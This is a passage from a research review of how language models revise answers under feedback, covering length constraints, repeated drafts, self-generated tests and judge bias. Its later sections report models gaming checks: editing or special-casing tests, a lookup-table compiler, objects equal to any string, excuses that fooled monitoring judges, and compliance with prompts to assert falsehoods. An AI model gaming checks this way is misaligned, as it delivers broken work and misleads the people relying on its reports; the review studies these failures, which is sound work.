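| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

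GPT-5.6 Sol's exact-length result is strong evidence that a model can use feedback. With one draft and eight revisions, the model reached the correct length 99.6% of the time. By the pass@k formula, nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of being correct, would include a correct one at most about 38% of the time.

Model size did not predict the other results well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better on average than Qwen3 32B and several larger commercial models. The comparison is a little unfair to the Qwen3 models, because they ran with their thinking mode switched off.

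A model might fail because its first draft is further from the target. To test this, different models revised the same drafts in 240 exact-length cases. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. With the other models' drafts, Llama succeeded in 81.2% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 8.3% to 25.4% for the models that wrote them. The differences therefore come mainly from how the models revise.

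### Correcting a text's length

Let W(y) be the number of words in a text y and N the target. The error in draft t and the change made by the next revision are

d(t) = W(y(t)) − N and a(t) = W(y(t+1)) − W(y(t))

so the next error is d(t+1) = d(t) + a(t). The feedback requests a change of −d(t), and a revision gets the length right if a(t) = −d(t).

In a hypothetical example, a harbour notice must have exactly 100 words and include the phrase "last ferry", but the first draft has 112.

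| Draft | Words | Error | Change requested | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | +12 | −12 | −7 |
| 1 | 105 | +5 | −5 | −9 |
| 2 | 96 | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | | |

The model first cuts too little, then too much, and then adds the right number of words. Draft 3 passes if it still includes "last ferry". If the model dropped the phrase while rewriting a sentence, the checker reports it as missing, and the model has to put it back and cut two other words.

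Haitong Jiang and colleagues tested how models respond to such requests by giving them the same draft with different targets, from 50 fewer words to 50 more. For each of ten models, they plotted the median change in length against the change requested. A model that always made the requested change would follow the diagonal. The curves differed between models, but each model's curve stayed similar on new texts.

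Qwen3 30B-A3B left the word count unchanged in about 60% of cases. Qwen3 32B cut too much when shortening a text and added too little when lengthening one. Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the share of edits in the right direction from 30.7% to 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 39.1% to 47.4% for Qwen3 8B.

Gemma 2 9B's single edits stayed fairly close to the diagonal, but the model succeeded in less than a third of exact-length cases, because the loop ends only when the length is exactly right and every phrase is present. The curves were also weak predictors of what models did in full revision loops. Using a model's own curve instead of one shared by all the models reduced the average prediction error by 11%, from 17.45 to 15.54 words. For six of the nine models in this test, predicting no change in length would have been more accurate.

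### Returning to earlier drafts

In most unsuccessful runs, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 84.8% of failures on exact length, 78.7% on lexical constraints and 90.2% on compositional constraints. About half or more of the failures ended with three identical drafts in a row. The models that the researchers ran themselves always chose the most probable next token, which makes exact repetition more likely. But when three of these models sampled tokens at random on 60 cases instead, success rates changed by about five percentage points or less.

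Repetition predicted failure later in the run. Among exact-length cases still unsolved after four revisions, runs made up entirely of repeats had about 95% lower odds of later success than runs with none, after adjustment for the model and the remaining error. More revisions rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded.

Old drafts in the prompt may encourage the copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that call software tools. All six were more likely to repeat a failed call exactly when the prompt contained that call and its error message. None of the models' preferred next steps matched the failed call before it appeared in the prompt, but 19% did afterwards. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the prompt, whatever the error message said. The models could sometimes use the message, but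 their tendency to copy was much stronger.

This is a problem for the reasoning behind Self-Refine, which keeps old drafts in the prompt so that the model won't repeat its mistakes. But removing the old drafts doesn't reliably reduce repetition or improve the final result. Haitong Jiang and colleagues took runs with an exact-length requirement in which the model had begun to repeat itself. They continued each run twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and its feedback. Without the history, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a new text at the next step 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. Final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. With other models and constraints, the effect ranged from a large decrease in repetition to a large increase, while final success usually changed little.

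The strongest models avoid most of this on checkable text, but models also repeat failed answers in programming. Yen and colleagues found that some revised programs were exact copies of the failed attempt, more often with DeepSeek and Qwen models than with the others they compared. They also had an annotator check whether revisions addressed each point of the feedback. Some revisions changed parts of the answer that had drawn no criticism. Others addressed every point but failed because they broke a requirement the earlier attempt had met.

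### Hard reasoning in newer models

The two Jiang studies are hard to compare directly because an instruction to delete 12 words specifies the result, while a critique of an AIME solution may identify the mistake and still leave most of the mathematics to do. High scores on word counts therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would follow every critique of a difficult proof. But the solver models in *Feedback Friction* date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

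Newer results on difficult tasks are mixed. With guided feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 passed almost every RefineBench problem, but Claude Opus 4.7 still failed half of the DKR tasks.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on planning puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 68% of them when the feedback suggested what to do and the prompt demonstrated a search procedure. When the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%. Both reached that score when the system only saved their progress and prompted them again, so the content of the feedback may have added nothing. Llama 3.1 8B, which revised word counts well, solved no puzzles.

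A bare verdict of right or wrong can do little to help a model on a hard problem, even when the verdict is correct. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model answered questions about chemical reactions and was then told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers and abandoned 22–32% of its right ones. The model responded to the verdict by changing its answer, but the new answer was seldom right. The critiques in *Feedback Friction* worked much better than bare verdicts, so some apparent failures to use feedback may be due to a lack of useful detail in the feedback.

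### Feedback on a model's own answer

Models acting as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. If they also resisted corrections to it, a simple remedy would be to have another model do the revision. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist such corrections. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word.

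They collected drafts that failed a requirement, and for each one found a small edit that fixed the failure without breaking anything else, according to IFEval's own checker. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, where the text appeared simply as "a draft response". Neither model knew that the checker had approved the edit. The measure is

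G = author's rejection rate − other model's rejection rate

so a positive G means that authors are more resistant to correction.

In the main test, which used 85 drafts from four model families, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference, G, was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test detected no effect of authorship. When the models that wrote the drafts rejected an edit, they almost always cited a flaw in it, and only one of the 39 rejections was based on a preference for the original. One model objected that an edit added the required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme.

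The result makes it unlikely that the failures in *Feedback Friction* came from models favoring their own answers. But Guey and Bougault used mid-range models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the best ones make too few mistakes on IFEval. The requirements were also simple, and authorship might matter more for an argument or for style. Finally, the models only had to approve a finished edit, which is easier than writing one.

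The comparison also depends on which model is the outsider. Models from all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits to their own drafts, while outsiders' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini's drafts to 43.6% for Llama 3.3 70B's. Much of the apparent difference between families therefore reflects how strict the outsiders were. Guey and Bougault recommend having every other family judge each draft, which would separate the effect of strictness from that of authorship.

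## What happens when the feedback is wrong or can be gamed

A refinement loop moves answers towards whatever its feedback rewards. This works while the feedback matches what the user wants. When it doesn't, the loop can fail in three ways, all of which the odd-numbers problem illustrates. The correct function adds the odd numbers at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, so [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12.

| Failure | Program | Test | Result |
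|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The correct function | [5, 8, 7, 1], wrongly expecting 1 | The test fails, and the model may break the function |
| Missed error | The faulty function, which counts positions from one | [3, 3], expecting 3 | The test passes, and the loop stops |
| Gamed check | A function that returns 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1] and 0 for every other list | [5, 8, 7, 1], expecting 12 | The test passes, although the function adds nothing |

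A bad answer can pass when the feedback misses an error already in the draft or when the answer games the check. The revision loop can produce answers that game the check, so extra rounds may make gaming more likely.

### Tests that the model writes for itself

Many programming tasks come without tests, but a model can write its own. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with four models in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. Each model wrote a program and ten tests, and revised the program if it failed any of them.

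When GPT-4o wrote tests for HumanEval problems, 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct, but only 59.2% of its sets of ten tests were entirely correct. The second figure matters because one wrong test can mislead the debugging loop. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, only 44.5% of the sets were entirely correct.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more grading tests. The last three columns give results after two rounds of detailed feedback.

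| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests | Model's own tests | Values during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

All four models improved when they used the benchmark's tests and got worse when they used tests they had written themselves. With its own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell further when the feedback was more detailed. It lost 9.7 points when it saw the failing test and 2.4 points when it learned only that the program had failed.

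At most 12.2% of GPT-4o's first programs needed repair, but 40.9% of its test sets contained a wrong test. Even if every faulty program was tested with one of those sets, correct programs on about 29% of the problems were too. A correct program fails a wrong test, so at least 70% of the programs that failed their tests were correct.

On harder problems, the first program is wrong more often, so a failed test is more likely to indicate a real bug. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only whether its program passed or failed its own tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score stayed at 55.8% with the same feedback and fell to 49.3% when the feedback included test details. Writing more tests didn't help either. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem on HumanEval, the share of test sets with no errors fell to 48.2%, because the extra tests covered more unusual cases.

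For the last column of the table, the system ran the program on the test inputs and showed the model the values of the variables after each block of code. These values came from a real run, unlike the "traces" in the original Self-Debugging experiments. The system left out the expected outputs and the verdict, so a wrong expected output could not mislead the model. The gains were small, and the method's main advantage is that it does less harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost 1.8 points on HumanEval+, but on LiveCodeBench all four models finished 0.5 to 1.6 points above their starting scores.

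Models have improved since then, but in *ExecCritic* GPT-5.6's own tests still added less than a point on the harder software problems.

### A wrong test breaks a correct program

Chen and colleagues describe a case from HumanEval in which GPT-4o had to write `can_arrange`, a function that should return the position of the last element smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. GPT-4o's program was correct, but one of its tests expected 1 where the right answer was 4. GPT-4o changed its reading of the task to fit the test and broke the program.

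The list [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] shows how this can happen. Every element after the first is smaller than the one before it, and the last of these is at position 4. A correct program can search backwards from the end:

```
def can_arrange(arr):
    for i in range(len(arr) - 1, 0, -1):
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            return i
    return -1
```

If the test expects 1, the position of the first drop, the feedback is "expected 1, got 4". A model that follows this feedback can change the second line to `for i in range(1, len(arr))`, which searches from the front and returns 1.

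The broken program also passes both examples in the task description, because [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] has only one drop, which is both the first and the last, and [1, 2, 3] has none. The loop therefore ends with a program that passes every test but is worse than the original. When GPT-4o was given the values from the run instead, it concluded that its program did what the task required and left it unchanged.

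### Essays that improve only in the judge's eyes

Essays can't be checked by running tests, as code can, so refinement loops often rely on a model's score to measure progress. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to that score in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, starting with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one model acted as both a judge, which scored and criticised the essay, and an author, which revised it. Both roles had the same marking guide, covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people with a background in the humanities also scored each version, without seeing the earlier ones.

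If J(t) is the judge's average score for version t and H(t) is the human average, the quantity of interest is

gap(t) = J(t) − H(t)

With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was small for the original essays and then grew. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the end. Grammar was the only area where people agreed that the essays kept getting better. This is reward hacking without any training, similar to a policy exploiting an over-optimised reward model.

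When the same model, GPT-3.5, scored each version in a new conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so its general preferences in essays don't fully explain the problem. The gap between its scores and the human ones appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. If one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the marking guide in the same way.

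The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human scores rose in the later drafts, so stronger models may be less prone to it. The sample was small and both models are old. The result is still a reason for caution about loops like Self-Refine, which keeps the history in the prompt and on some tasks returns the draft the model itself scored highest.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured gaming by altering tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict the task description, so that no program that followed the description could pass. In one task, the correct count is 2 but the altered test expects 3. They told the models to stop and report flawed tests, so any pass meant that a model had violated its instructions.

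GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the tests had one wrong expected value, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems need only a single function, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected value.

Some models edited the tests. Others special-cased them, writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected result. Some tricks were more elaborate. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function would return a different result the second time a test called it.

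Letting models resubmit after feedback on failed tests raised their average success rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports how often newer models edited the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 21% of sessions and Claude Fable 5 in 11%. When the models had memories of earlier, harmless sessions, the rates were 68% and 14%. These figures don't include other ways of cheating, so the totals could be higher.

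Impossible tasks exaggerate the problem, because a model that tries hard to pass has no honest way to do so. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the 30 tasks were all possible. They ranged from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Coding agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

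One extreme case involved a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and wrote 2,900 lines of code to look them up. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

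Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though they accept that it isn't deliberate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) takes the more convincing view that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. The database's failure is better described as a missed error. The result is the same for the user, and more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results.

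Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The same model did best with exact feedback on constrained writing, so a model that is very good at satisfying a checker can still exploit a faulty one.

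### False corrections from users

A user who wrongly insists that an answer is mistaken also raises a false alarm. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, they challenged it with a different answer from another model. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

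They varied the wording of the challenge. For comparison, they also showed the model both answers side by side in a new conversation and asked it to pick the better one. As in the break-even rule for a round of revision, let A be the share of wrong answers corrected and B the share of right answers lost. If a share w of the challenges are right, the change in accuracy on the disputed questions is

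change = w × A − (1 − w) × B

The first two columns below are averages over the eight models. The other three come from applying the formula to those averages, assuming that A and B don't change with w.

| Form of the challenge | Wrong answers corrected, A (%) | Right answers abandoned, B (%) | Change if w = 20% | Change if w = 50% | Change if w = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 55.7 | 31.1 | −14 | +12 | +47 |
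| The other answer with full reasoning | 66.4 | 45.2 | −23 | +11 | +55 |
| The other answer alone, formally worded | 31.7 | 16.4 | −7 | +8 | +27 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5 | 42.5 | −21 | +11 | +54 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9 | 75.7 | −42 | +9 | +76 |

A bare assertion persuaded models more often than a full argument did. It led them to correct almost all their mistakes, but also to abandon three-quarters of their right answers.

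This is why there is a trade-off between accepting correction and resisting false correction. A model can't reliably tell whether a challenge is right, so making it more willing to change its answer raises both A and B. That works best when the critic is nearly always right, but is very harmful when the critic is usually wrong. The only way to avoid the trade-off is for the model to get better at telling good challenges from bad ones, which would raise A and lower B. The models had some of this ability. In every condition they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and the challenges that persuaded them contained better reasoning on average.

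These results seem to conflict with *Feedback Friction*, where models kept giving wrong answers despite near-perfect critiques. Llama 4 Scout was tested in both studies, and here it abandoned 96.6% of its right answers when someone asserted a wrong one. A likely explanation is that these challenges usually included an answer the model could copy, while the critiques in *Feedback Friction* withheld the correct answer, so the model had to work it out. Llama 4 Scout abandoned fewer right answers, 64.2%, when a challenge mentioned a disagreement without giving the other answer, although the wording differed in other ways too.

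The models Kim and Khashabi tested are no longer current. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first of 16 models on a test of resistance to user pressure, with 4.5 out of 5. But the test has only eight prompts, and a high score doesn't show that a model still accepts valid corrections. Progress has also been uneven. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but it more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low.

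### Hidden tests and stricter instructions

Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on ordinary tasks because the models lost useful information. Making the tests read-only kept those scores higher. Read-only tests work best for models that cheat mainly by editing tests, as the Claude models did, but they don't prevent models from writing code that special-cases the tests.

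A sensible compromise is to use visible tests for repair and hidden ones for the final decision, as RLEF does in training. Hidden tests exposed the lookup-table compiler immediately. But if a developer reports each hidden failure back to the agent, the agent can game those tests too.

Better visible tests are a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. They suggest that extra tests help if the agent can build the program properly but lacks the feedback to do so, and can backfire if the combinations are too hard for it.

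Stricter instructions can reduce cheating, though how much depends on the task and the model. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told it to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Also telling it to stop and explain any flawed test cut the rate to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both newer models, each tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7.

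Instructions can also change how models cheat. In the cybersecurity tasks used in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), prompts shifted the cheating from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test.

### Independent judges and several sources

The same model can be a more independent judge in a new conversation. In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5 gave more accurate scores when it hadn't seen the conversation. Kim and Khashabi found that comparing the answers side by side in a new conversation gave the largest net correction when half the challenges were right. A new conversation is easy to start, but even with one, models still abandoned almost a third of their right answers.

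Independent judges also miss much of the cheating when the work is complicated. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in transcripts. The models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One SWE-bench task was to stop using an outdated database setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer that setting. The agent made the program do so and described the change as "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted this explanation.

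Using several sources of feedback can reduce false alarms if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two such checkers each reject 30% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. If the loop revises an answer only when both reject it, it will revise 9% of the good answers but only 64% of the bad ones. If the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds little. GPT-4o wrote all 20 tests in its larger set, which contained more mistakes than the set of ten. In the deep-research experiment, a second search could find the same planted documents as the first. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, which is better evidence for combining different kinds of checker.

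### Small edits and permission to stop

Limiting the size of an edit protects the rest of the answer. In a pilot study, Guey and Bougault generated small edits to fix single violations in 11 drafts, and none of the edits broke another requirement. The requirements were simple and mostly independent, so this is weak evidence for essays or large programs. A size limit also can't stop a correction that is itself wrong. The change that breaks `can_arrange` affects a single line, and RARR changed only a few characters when it replaced NBC with MeTV.

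Letting a model leave its answer unchanged deals with false alarms more directly. Zhong and colleagues let models end the loop by flagging a task for human attention. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Liu and Meng's verify-first prompt similarly stopped GPT-4o-mini from changing right answers to wrong ones.

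The drawback is that models will also reject some good corrections, as Guey and Bougault's models did with about 15% of those to their own drafts. This matters little if most drafts are already right, but more if most of them need repair.
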